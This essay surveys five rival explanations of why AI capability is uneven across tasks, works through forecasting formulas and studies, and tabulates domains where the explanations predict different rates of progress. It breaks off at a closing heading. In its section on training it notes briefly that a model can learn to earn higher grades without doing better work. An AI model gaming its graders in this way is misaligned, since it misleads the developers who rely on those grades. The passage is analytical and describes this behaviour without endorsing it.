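# How rival explanations of uneven AI capability make different forecasts

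## Uneven AI capability and the five explanations of it

An AI system has uneven capability, often called jaggedness, when it does very well at some tasks and badly at others that people find about equally hard. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, operate a computer and work on a problem for hours. Each of the five explanations attributes the unevenness to a different factor: how easily anyone can check the work, how much recorded data there is to learn from, how much of the skill has never been written down, how long the task takes, and how hard developers have tried.

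AI capability has remained uneven even as it has risen very fast. AI recently helped to produce computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which are among the hardest problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. But the questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to get every variant right on repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong in a trial, so the exam is good evidence that such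 failures exist but not of how often an ordinary user meets them.

Long professional work shows a different contrast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

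AI capability is also uneven within software work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the company's coding agents speed up its own researchers. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a training run but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

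In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) thinks the gaps in the newest models' abilities are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This is slightly at odds with the coffee mug example, but both can be true, because someone who asks each question once will see a right answer nearly every time.

### Where the phrase comes from

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces uneven AI capability back to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning takes a computer relatively little computation while low-level perception takes a great deal. The phrase "jagged frontier" dates from September 2023, when *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) used it to describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group.

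*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues 2026, journal version) reports an experiment with 758 consultants, some working without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within the model's reach, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On a managerial task that the researchers picked because it lay outside the model's reach, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to get the right answer. The experiment shows how much worse people can do when they misjudge the frontier, but not where the frontier lies, since the researchers chose in advance which tasks fell on which side.

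In a 2023 post quoted by the broadcasting trade site NAB Amplify, Mollick described the frontier of AI capability as an invisible wall. Writing a sonnet and writing a poem of exactly 50 words look about equally hard to a person, but they were on opposite sides of the wall for the models of 2023.

The word "jagged" only makes sense by comparison with people, and Morris and colleagues build their measure on that. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result, at 3 in their example, so that one wildly superhuman score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of these capped scores across tasks:

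J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the capped score on task i, z̄ is the average of those scores and N is the number of tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything gets an index of 0. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in contest mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91, so a new model can be both better and more even than the one before it. This is only an illustration, since it uses two tasks and a different pair might well have shown the reverse.

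### How developers train a model

The developer first trains the model to predict text, adjusting it a little at a time so that it gives a higher probability to each next word in a huge collection of recorded text. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solved game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 symbols describe the starting board, and each later one names the tile that moves, so a model that learns to guess the next symbol is learning to guess the next move.

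Training of this kind scores the model on how closely it matches the record, not on whether it solves the puzzle. The data explanation starts from this fact, because a model has little to imitate where people have recorded little. According to the tacit-knowledge explanation, which starts from the same fact, a record of any length may leave out some of the skill.

The next explanation is practice. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely. The program can check code by running tests, and mathematics by using an answer key or by verifying every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. A model trained this way can go beyond what people have written down, because a correct attempt earns a reward even if no one has used that method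 before.

The verifiability explanation rests on the need to check an attempt before rewarding it. Task length also matters, because an attempt that runs for many hours uses a lot of computing and may end in a single verdict that does little to show which step went wrong.

For many tasks, no program can tell a good attempt from a bad one, so developers use graders. People may compare two answers and pick the better one, and the developer may train a second model to predict their picks so that it can grade far more answers than people could. Or experts may write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to mark the answer. These grades are noisier than test results, and a model can learn to get higher grades without doing better work. Grading also costs money, as do the practice problems and checking programs of the previous step, so someone has to decide which skills are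 worth the expense. The commercial-effort explanation begins with that decision. Developers mix these methods and alternate between them.

### The five explanations

The verifiability explanation holds that AI improves fastest where an attempt is quick, cheap and reliable to check. Its best-known statement comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the fact that some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku takes a while to fill in and moments to verify. Other claims run the opposite way: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, and finding out whether it is good for people takes years. "Verifier's law" is Wei's name for the idea that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

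1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei's reason is that when the conditions hold, a developer can make many adjustments to the model, and each one carries a lot of information. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes thorough tests, so the verifiability of a kind of work can change.

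Wei's evidence is weaker than the mechanism he proposes. He points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, were easy to verify and that models have solved them. But he also observes that a hard-to-grade benchmark would have had difficulty becoming popular. If hard-to-check tasks seldom become benchmarks, solved benchmarks are not evidence that models do worse on those tasks.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view from the history of computing. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify it as a set of rules, and that now it is whether a model can practice the task. The practice environment has to be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Karpathy's conditions describe the practice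 environment, while Wei's mostly describe the check. The difference matters for work such as surgery, where the result may be clear enough but the operation can't be restarted on the same patient.

Karpathy says that when a task fails the conditions, the model must either pick up the skill through generalization from other training, "fingers crossed", or learn it by weaker means such as imitation. Imitation needs examples, and according to the data explanation, AI improves fastest where many recorded examples of the work exist.

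*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, discusses this explanation clearly. Narayanan argues that a system that books travel, for example, will have to learn from its failures on real tasks inside real organizations. Collecting that experience takes time, and few people want to be the test subjects. Cotra describes the divide as one between data that is easy to collect, such as games and code, and data that is hard to collect.

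They disagree about transfer, where training a model on some tasks improves it on others it was not trained on. Cotra describes a hope she attributes to AI companies, that after perhaps ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need ten thousand real examples to learn a lawyer's job instead of ten million. If transfer works that well, scarce data would no longer be much of an obstacle, and scarce checks would matter less too. Narayanan accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view.

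Simulated experience is a borderline case. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) borrows the "sim-to-real gap", the loss of performance when a robot leaves the simulation it learned in. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill carried over to a real robot without changes, but the method works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks similar gaps help explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but isn't close to transforming law, architecture or sales.

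The tacit-knowledge explanation is much older than language models. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that much human skill rests on rules people follow without being aware of them. His slogan was "We can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor took up this idea under the name "Polanyi's paradox", according to an account by the philosopher John Danaher published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Autor was concerned with automation by conventional software, which requires a programmer to spell out the rules of a task. Nobody can do that for skills such as recognizing a face or judging whether a paragraph is persuasive.

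As Autor recognized, machine learning gets around part of that obstacle because a system can use examples to infer rules that no one could have stated. For language models, the explanation therefore needs a narrower form, in which AI lags at skills that people pass on through practice and never write down. This version overlaps with the data explanation, but the two lead to different forecasts. More documents of the same kind should help if the problem is a shortage of examples, but not if practitioners leave the crucial part of the skill out of everything they write.

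The literature treats task length primarily as a measurement and secondarily as an explanation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measurement. METR researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then found the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). According to Faisal, the horizon of the best models was doubling roughly every 3.6 months by November 2026.

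According to this explanation, AI fails more often the longer a task takes a person, and the length it can manage grows over time. The simplest reason is that longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step it has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times longer. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates them, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can let a model complete much longer tasks. The explanation leaves open whether an hour of programming and an hour of negotiation are equally hard for a model. METR's early work concentrated on software, where that question hardly arises.

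The remaining explanation is that AI is good at what developers have paid to make it good at. Mollick comes close to this view in an earlier essay, *The Shape of AI*, which argues that weaknesses that hold back a whole system attract the attention of AI companies, "the way math ability rapidly improved once it became an obvious barrier". He calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term the historian Thomas Hughes used for the one lagging problem that stalls a technology such as an electrical grid. Mollick's example is image generation. Poor pictures had kept AI from making decent presentation slides, and once Google improved image generation, AI could suddenly make them.

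Mollick doesn't offer the commercial-effort explanation as a rival to the others, and on its own it is hard to test, because anyone can look at a skill that AI has mastered and conclude that developers must have worked on it. A proper test requires independent evidence of that effort, such as spending on data, graders or practice environments.

### Several explanations at once

Few writers hold only one of these views. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave four reasons to expect unevenness to last. The first is that some tasks are easier to check than others. She contrasts code and mathematics with business strategy, event planning and scheduling summer camps for several children.

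Toner's second reason is that the context for some jobs is easier to give a model than the context for others. A codebase is already text that someone can paste in, but a colleague of hers who manages grants has to know which university web portals do what, which guidance documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception. The third reason is adversaries. A research team can use AI among people who all want it to work, while a military user faces an enemy with a strong incentive to make it fail. The fourth is physical work. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts by hand and rebuilds them when they don't quite fit, and she doubts that a model without decades of lab experience could advise him as a veteran of the lab once did.

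The grants office and the chemistry lab both fit the tacit-knowledge explanation, and the grants office is also short of usable data. Adversaries fit none of the five very well. Other writers add further explanations. Narayanan stresses the consequences of errors, and Mollick stresses that language models don't permanently learn from new tasks as they do them.

The coffee mug example shows how the explanations can depend on one another. The answer is a number that anyone can check, the task takes seconds, and pictures of household objects are plentiful. A defender of verifier's law can reply that the law concerns how easy a skill is to train, and that perhaps no developer has tried to train this one. That may be right, but the reply relies on commercial effort to defend the explanation based on verifiability.

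### Why the choice matters

All five explanations fit AI's skill at coding, so that skill can't show which of them is right. Tests check a program in seconds, public archives hold vast amounts of code, and most of what a programmer needs to know is written down. The work can also be divided into pieces of almost any length, and AI companies badly want models that can code, both to sell and to use in their own research. Competition mathematics is nearly as unhelpful for choosing between the explanations. It has answer keys, decades of published solutions, explicit reasoning and problems that take hours at most, and developers competed openly for medals.

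The explanations disagree about cases where the favorable conditions don't all occur together, such as a legal judgment, a failed laboratory procedure or a proof in a field with few practitioners. Toner thinks the question matters because the order in which capabilities arrive affects who gains power and who can manage the change. Narayanan suggests making progress on such disputes by stating the competing worldviews, working out what we should observe if each were right, and comparing that with what happens.

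## How each explanation yields a forecast, and where the forecasts part

To forecast from any of the five explanations, we need a rule that predicts how fast AI should improve at a task from features of that task, such as how easy it is to check an attempt. The explanations don't quite provide such a rule. For example, "AI improves fastest where work is easy to check" doesn't specify how easy checking has to be, or what happens when the check is easy but wrong a fifth of the time.

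A rule also needs a unit for measuring progress. Percentage points are awkward because a model that already succeeds 95% of the time has only five left to gain. Log-odds work better. They are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, and 88% about 2.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to about 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, a gain of roughly 0.35 a year in log-odds. A forecast of fast progress on a task should be clearly above that rate, and a forecast of slow progress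 clearly below it.

### Five forecasting rules

**Verifiability.** Applying the rule requires knowing the cost of one check, the time from attempt to verdict, and the noise, meaning how often the check passes bad work or fails good work. Progress should be faster as each of these falls. Verifiability has no unit, so Wei's "proportional" can't be taken literally, and the rule can rank tasks but can't measure the gaps between them. Wei also makes a firmer prediction that any solvable problem meeting all five of his conditions will be solved within a few years. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work, which is harder to verify, to lag.

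The rule should use how hard it is to check a practice attempt, even if the eventual user has no way to check anything, because the explanation is about training. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes two situations that people conflate. A coding task may come with its own tests, so anyone can check a solution to that problem. In competition mathematics, the developer has an answer key for the training problems, but checking a new answer without a key is almost as hard as working it out. Both count as verifiable for training.

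*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a model that compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. One of its four categories, the "Runaway Risk Zone", contains work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A forecaster who measured verification costs only at the point of use would expect that category to be nearly empty.

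**Data.** Here the rule needs the number of recorded examples of the work, including attempts that failed. More examples don't always help. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a formula in which a model's error depends on whichever is scarcer, training data or model size. In simplified form:

error = max( A/N^α , B/D^β ) + floor

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of data, and A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the mix of tasks. The floor is the uncertainty that remains however large the model gets. If the model-size term is larger than the data term, doubling the data does little. The data explanation therefore applies to domains where the data term is larger, and a forecaster should expect a jump in those domains when a new source of records appears.

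New sources of data appear over time. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which each task generates its own data as people do it, and data from one task can also raise productivity at another. The count of a task's data should therefore include the data that will exist by the date the forecast is for, plus a share of the data from related tasks.

**Tacit knowledge.** This explanation requires measuring the share of a skill that someone has written down, and there is no standard way to do that. One could give capable newcomers every relevant document but no apprenticeship, and see how much of the gap to an experienced practitioner they close. If they close 80% of it, about a fifth of the skill is unwritten. An easier method is to ask people about their own work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*,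 Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had 410 employees weigh how much their work depends on various mental capacities, reasoning that people forecast AI badly but know what their own job demands. Such self-reports are doubtful for tacit knowledge, because by Polanyi's account people can't fully report what they know.

The rule should leave out facts that are merely missing from the prompt. Majumdar splits the gap between the best possible reliability and perfection into a part that extra information would close and a part that comes from subjective judgment. A firm's unwritten house style belongs to the first part, because somebody can write it down. The share of tacit knowledge can also shrink for a whole profession when experts turn their own experience into training data, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". So the tacit-knowledge explanation forecasts slow progress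 only where practitioners can't or won't record what they know.

**Task length.** This rule needs only the time a skilled person takes, and it's the only one of the five with a standard formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·log₁₀T)))

T is the length of the task. The constant a sets the overall level of success, and b, which is normally negative, is the change in log-odds when the task gets ten times longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate a = 1.02 and b = −0.27, which match their average success rate when T is in minutes. For a one-hour task, log₁₀60 is 1.78, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.78 = 0.54 and the chance of success is 63%. The chance falls to 57% for a ten-hour task and 50% for a hundred-hour task.

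When the same researchers fitted the formula to METR's data, which come mostly from software and research tasks, they got b = −1.08. From the same starting point of 63% at one hour, this slope gives 37% at ten hours and 17% at a hundred. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope. Errors in people's estimates of task length could flatten the workers' curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work is a more likely reason, since their tasks are more open-ended than METR's, which have more definite answers.

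How steeply success falls as tasks get longer could depend on the kind of work. The slope is steep where longer tasks have much longer chains of steps that must all go right, and shallow where they mostly add more of the same work, in steps that don't depend on each other. In about half of the 22 occupational groups in the survey, task length had no detectable effect on success. A forecaster who applies METR's slope to legal work or nursing could be badly wrong.

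The formula becomes a forecast when we add a yearly gain, c, to the log-odds. The length of task at which a model succeeds half the time then grows by a factor of 10^(c/|b|) each year. With c = 0.35, it grows about twentyfold a year on the shallow slope and about twofold on the steep one. The same yearly gain in reliability can look explosive or modest when expressed as a time horizon, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates.

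A forecast based on commercial effort requires knowing how much developers spend on a skill, measured before the results come in. Developers rarely publish these figures, so a forecaster would have to rely on signs such as job advertisements for expert graders or the benchmarks that companies choose to report at a launch.

Karpathy's *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which a language model wrote from his talk and he read and posted, comes closest to a single rule that covers several explanations. Its "rough formula" is that a spike in capability is approximately verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. As an example, Karpathy suggests that GPT-4 may have improved at chess because OpenAI put much more chess data into its training.

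Because the formula multiplies its factors, one factor near zero is enough to prevent a spike, however high the others are. Each explanation in its pure form conflicts with this, because it puts nearly all the weight on one factor. The formula arguably counts commercial effort twice, since economic value is a large part of what draws developers' attention. It leaves out tacit knowledge and task length.

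### Transfer as the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis, the default that a test tries to reject, is the strongest form of transfer, in which general ability rises everywhere and the features of a task matter little. In the formula, every task gets about the same yearly gain. Some tasks may remain harder than others for years, but the gaps in log-odds between them stay roughly constant.

The evidence for this looks strong at first. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 versions of recent models with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which were built to imitate paid work. A single principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of it. The four paid-work benchmarks didn't form a separate group. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that one capability number per model predicts most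 benchmark scores well. It also describes an analysis by Burnham that found a second component, "Claudiness", for models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

The single component doesn't fully account for the scores. When Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the rest, three factors did slightly better than one, but only with the simpler, linear methods. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. But the first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, so the drop may be due to which models happened to have scores.

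A more basic problem with these percentages is that they don't show how fast each ability is improving. If AI gained 1.0 a year in log-odds at coding and 0.1 a year at law, both steadily, every newer model would beat every older one at both. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly and one component would explain all the variation, even though coding was improving ten times as fast. Zhu and Krakauer both rescale each benchmark to the same spread before they look for components, which removes the difference in rates that the five explanations disagree about. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor, as we would expect if everything were improving, whether at similar or different rates.

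Mertens and colleagues offer a better test because they compare the gains themselves. Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were similar across most occupational groups. They call this pattern a "rising tide", in contrast to a "crashing wave", where models improve abruptly on one set of tasks. If the trend holds, they project that the best models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the study's tasks by 2030, which they treat as an upper bound.

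This is evidence for the null hypothesis, but the survey's design favored it. GPT-4 first screened out tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to save time. The researchers then put all the necessary information into each prompt and told the models to answer in at most 700 words. Such tasks can't depend on an unwritten fact about the office or on a week of work with files and colleagues, which is where some of the explanations predict AI will struggle.

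### Why coding and competition mathematics can't decide

Coding and competition mathematics score high on every feature in the five rules except length, and short examples are easy to find. Suppose that under each explanation, AI had a 90% probability of becoming very good at coding. It did become very good, so the likelihood ratio between any two explanations (how many times more probable the result is under one than under the other) is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and our relative confidence in them should not change. If a result instead has an 80% probability under one explanation and 20% under another, the ratio is 4, and observing that result should shift our confidence considerably toward the first.

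Karpathy's formula also shows this problem. Each factor can be scored from 0 to 1 and raised to a power that reflects how much it matters. Coding scores about 1 on every factor, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so AI's success at coding is compatible with verifiability being the only factor that matters or not mattering at all. More ordinary coding benchmarks won't help determine how much it matters.

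Wei and Karpathy wrote when AI was already improving quickly at code and mathematics, and anyone proposing an explanation then would have made sure it fitted that progress. So only cases that Wei and Karpathy didn't have in view count as evidence for their explanations.

### Scoring 17,951 tasks for reinforcement learning

One way to find better cases is to score many tasks on their features and look for unusual ones. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) does this for 17,951 tasks in 894 US occupations, rating how feasible it would be to build an environment in which an AI model could learn each task by reinforcement learning.

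A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the scoring. It first decided whether a task requires a physical body. If so, the task got zero, which happened to 43.9% of those with a valid score. It then rated each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning:

1. how definite a check of the result can be;
2. how cheaply software can simulate the setting;
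3. how much of the relevant information is visible in digital form;
4. how similar one instance of the task is to the next;
5. how few decisions depend on earlier ones;
6. how often and how specifically feedback arrives;
7. how easily a program can operate the tools;
8. whether the task leaves a concrete product to grade.

The index is the average of the eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

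index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is then the average of its task scores, with more weight on its important duties. Data entry keyers score highest at 76, just ahead of proofreaders, while dishwashers and stonemasons score zero.

The first and sixth dimensions correspond to the verifiability explanation. The third comes close to measuring tacit knowledge, since its lowest score is for work whose critical information is "tacit or embodied". The fifth is a rough proxy for task length. The index doesn't measure how many recorded examples exist or what developers spend, so it can't test the explanations based on those two factors.

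Averaging also lets high scores on some dimensions offset a low score on another. A task with a 10 on seven dimensions and a 1 on checking would get an index of 87.5, higher than any occupation's, although nobody could tell good attempts from bad. A formula that multiplies its factors, as Karpathy's does, would put the same task near zero. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that no single dimension dominates once a task has passed the physical test, but a strict believer in verifier's law would disagree.

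#### Where two indexes disagree

Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare their results with a 2024 index by Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. The two indexes correlate at 0.91 across all occupations. When they leave out physical tasks, the correlation drops to 0.38, so most of the agreement came from both indexes giving low scores to manual work.

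Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high for reinforcement learning and low on the older index. Their work involves little text, but instruments quickly show whether a decision was right, and software can simulate much of the setting. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists score low for reinforcement learning and high on the older index. A language model can save a chief executive a lot of time on documents, but people disagree about what a good strategy is, and no one can replay a company's decisions to compare strategies.

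The microbiologists are a less useful case. They score low largely because the index leaves out robots, so laboratory work fails its physical test, and less because of any difficulty with checking. Among tasks that software alone could do, the forecasts differ most on the work of editors, writers and physicists.

If ease of checking matters most, AI should improve faster at running a simulated power plant than at writing a chief executive's strategy, even though a great deal has been published on business strategy. The data explanation suggests the opposite, unless plant operators share their logs. Neither index was built to test these explanations, and the older one measures usefulness at a given moment, so the disagreement between them can only suggest which occupations to compare.

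#### One component behind eight scores

Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that a single component explains 69.0% of the variation in the eight scores. It rises with every dimension, so tasks that are easy to check also tend to be easy to simulate, have visible information, and involve few chained decisions. A second component, almost entirely about access to tools, explains another 13.2%.

The explanations are hard to tell apart with ordinary tasks because the features they rely on tend to occur together. When two features have a correlation of r, separating their effects takes about 1/(1 − r²) times as many tasks as it would if they were unrelated. That is nearly three times as many at a correlation of 0.8 and about ten times as many at 0.95. We would learn more from a few dozen tasks that are easy to check but lack the other features expected to help AI than from a large random sample of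 office work.

Part of the 69% may come from the scoring method. The language model rated all eight dimensions of a task in a single response, so a generally favorable impression could have raised every score, as happens when people fill in questionnaires. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced very similar rankings of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97, but a bias shared by all three models would also produce that agreement. Prunty and colleagues asked employees instead of language models for this step and also found that workplace activities drew on much the same core of capacities, so some of the overlap is probably real.

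All of these scores are judgments about tasks, made by language models that have never done the jobs, and the researchers haven't yet checked the index against actual automation. A few results also look odd. For example, the scoring instructions use psychotherapy as their example of work that is hard to verify, yet mental health counselors score above the median occupation. This is probably because so many occupations lose points for physical work that the median is low, so a score above the median doesn't mean the work is easy to train.

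### The domains where the forecasts part

The table below applies the five rules to domains where features that usually occur together do not. "Fast" means the rule predicts that AI will reach a skilled person's level sooner than on a typical task, "slow" means later, and "silent" means the rule gives no clear answer. The marks are based on the general character of the work, because nobody has measured all five features in every domain.

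| Domain | Verifiability | Data | Tacit knowledge | Task length | Commercial effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Fast: a computer checks every step | Slow: formal proofs are scarce beside ordinary ones | Silent: the steps are explicit, the hunches behind them aren't | Silent: proofs take minutes to years | Fast: developers compete for mathematical results |
| Informal proof | Slow: an expert has to read each one | Fast: journals and textbooks are full of them | Slow: authors skip steps that experts take for granted | Silent: proofs take minutes to years | Fast: developers compete for mathematical results |
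| Legal judgment | Slow: competent lawyers disagree | Fast: courts publish huge archives | Slow: lawyers learn judgment in practice | Silent: the work runs from a memo to a long trial | Fast: legal work is a large market |
| Writing trained against rubrics | Slow: a rubric only approximates quality | Fast: published writing is plentiful | Slow: writers can't fully state what makes prose good | Fast: a short piece takes hours | Fast: developers pay for the rubrics |
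| Laboratory troubleshooting | Slow: repeating an experiment takes days or weeks | Slow: laboratories rarely publish failed runs | Slow: people learn technique at the bench | Fast: a diagnosis takes minutes or hours | Silent: spending is hard to see |
| Robotics with a good simulator | Fast: software scores and restarts each attempt | Fast: the simulator generates endless practice | Slow: nobody learns to move from a text | Fast: a movement takes seconds | Fast: robot makers pay for it |
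| Robotics without one | Slow: each attempt needs a real robot | Slow: recordings of touch and force are rare | Slow: nobody learns to move from a text | Fast: a movement takes seconds | Fast: robot makers pay for it |
| Event forecasting | Slow: the answer comes weeks or years later | Fast: news archives record past events | Silent: forecasters explain some of their method | Fast: one forecast takes hours | Silent: trading firms keep their spending secret |
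| Clinical outcomes | Slow: outcomes take months or years | Silent: records are plentiful but private | Slow: clinicians learn from patients | Fast: one prediction takes minutes | Fast: health care is a large market |
| Long tasks with a quick check | Fast: the final check is cheap | Silent: it depends on the subject | Silent: it depends on the subject | Slow: the work takes days or weeks | Fast: developers sell agents for long work |
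| Long tasks without one | Slow: judging the result takes long too | Silent: it depends on the subject | Silent: it depends on the subject | Slow: the work takes days or weeks | Fast: developers sell agents for long work |
| Solving set problems | Fast: people agree on what counts as a solution | Fast: solved problems are plentiful | Fast: the problem is fully stated | Silent: problems take minutes to years | Fast: solutions bring publicity |
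| Choosing research questions | Slow: the value shows years later | Slow: researchers seldom record rejected ideas | Slow: students learn taste from supervisors | Silent: a choice may take an hour or a year | Fast: AI companies want to automate research |
| Checkable tasks with little data or demand | Fast: a program can score them | Slow: few examples exist | Fast: the rules are explicit | Silent: they can be any length | Slow: almost nobody would pay |

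A domain separates two explanations when one mark is "fast" and the other is "slow". That gives at least one domain for each of the ten possible pairs:

| Pair of explanations | Domains that separate them |
|---|---|
| Verifiability and data | Formal proof, informal proof, legal judgment, writing, event forecasting, checkable tasks with little data or demand |
| Verifiability and tacit knowledge | Robotics with a good simulator |
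| Verifiability and task length | Writing, laboratory troubleshooting, robotics without a good simulator, event forecasting, clinical outcomes, long tasks with a quick check |
| Verifiability and commercial effort | Informal proof, legal judgment, writing, robotics without a good simulator, clinical outcomes, long tasks without a quick check, choosing research questions, checkable tasks with little data or demand |
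| Data and tacit knowledge | Informal proof, legal judgment, writing, robotics with a good simulator, checkable tasks with little data or demand |
| Data and task length | Laboratory troubleshooting, robotics without a good simulator |
| Data and commercial effort | Formal proof, robotics without a good simulator, choosing research questions |
| Tacit knowledge and task length | Writing, laboratory troubleshooting, both kinds of robotics, clinical outcomes |
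| Tacit knowledge and commercial effort | Informal proof, legal judgment, writing, both kinds of robotics, clinical outcomes, choosing research questions, checkable tasks with little data or demand |
| Task length and commercial effort | Long tasks with and without a quick check |

Solving set problems doesn't distinguish between any two of the explanations, for the same reason that competition mathematics doesn't. The table includes it as a counterpart to choosing research questions.

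Comparing paired rows gives better evidence than looking at single rows, because much else stays the same. Long tasks with and without a quick check differ only in the verifiability column, so a lasting gap in progress between them would be good evidence for the verifiability explanation. Comparing formal and informal proof is nearly as useful, since the verifiability and data explanations make opposite forecasts for each. Comparing the two kinds of robotics is less useful, because a good simulator supplies both the checks and the data, so a gap in progress between the two kinds wouldn't show which mattered.

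The transfer explanation has no column because it implies roughly equal progress in every row. Lasting differences in speed would count against its strong form, but a weaker form makes the other explanations harder to test against each other. If AI improves quickly at informal proof, the data explanation may be right, or the model may have learned from formal proofs and carried the skill over. Slow progress on a task that an explanation marks "fast" is stronger evidence against that explanation, provided someone has tried to train AI on the task.

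That condition makes the commercial effort explanation hard to test. Its column has eleven "fast" marks out of fourteen and only one "slow" mark, because people mostly study domains that somebody is paying to automate. The cleanest test of whether money is the main cause would therefore use tasks that almost no one has a reason to train a model on, but almost no one has a reason to measure those tasks either.

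## Formal and informal proof in mathematics

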